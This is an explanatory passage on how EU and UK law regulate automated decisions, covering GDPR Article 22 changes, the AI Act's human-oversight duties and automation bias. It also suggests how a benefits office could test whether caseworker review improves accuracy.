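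In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. One change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the proposal can become law.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's restrictions on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. A decision is treated as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.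 Sargeant and colleagues point out that British policy relies on such involvement as a primary safeguard although the evidence for it is mixed, especially when reviewers lack time, training or information about the case.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties, which now apply from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits.

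Making reviewers aware of over-reliance may not prevent it. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 for a business problem that it handled badly. Those trained to use it did worse than those who were not. The training was brief and the task was not a prediction, so this is weak evidence against training in general, but an office can't assume that training will make its caseworkers better reviewers.

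Neither Article 14 nor the British rules requires an office to show that review makes its decisions more accurate. The allowance office could test this by having its caseworkers record their own answers before they see the model's. Once it knew how long each illness had lasted, it could calculate both switching rates and compare the reviewed decisions with the model's. If the caseworkers made the results worse, the office would have to change their role or justify keeping it on other grounds.
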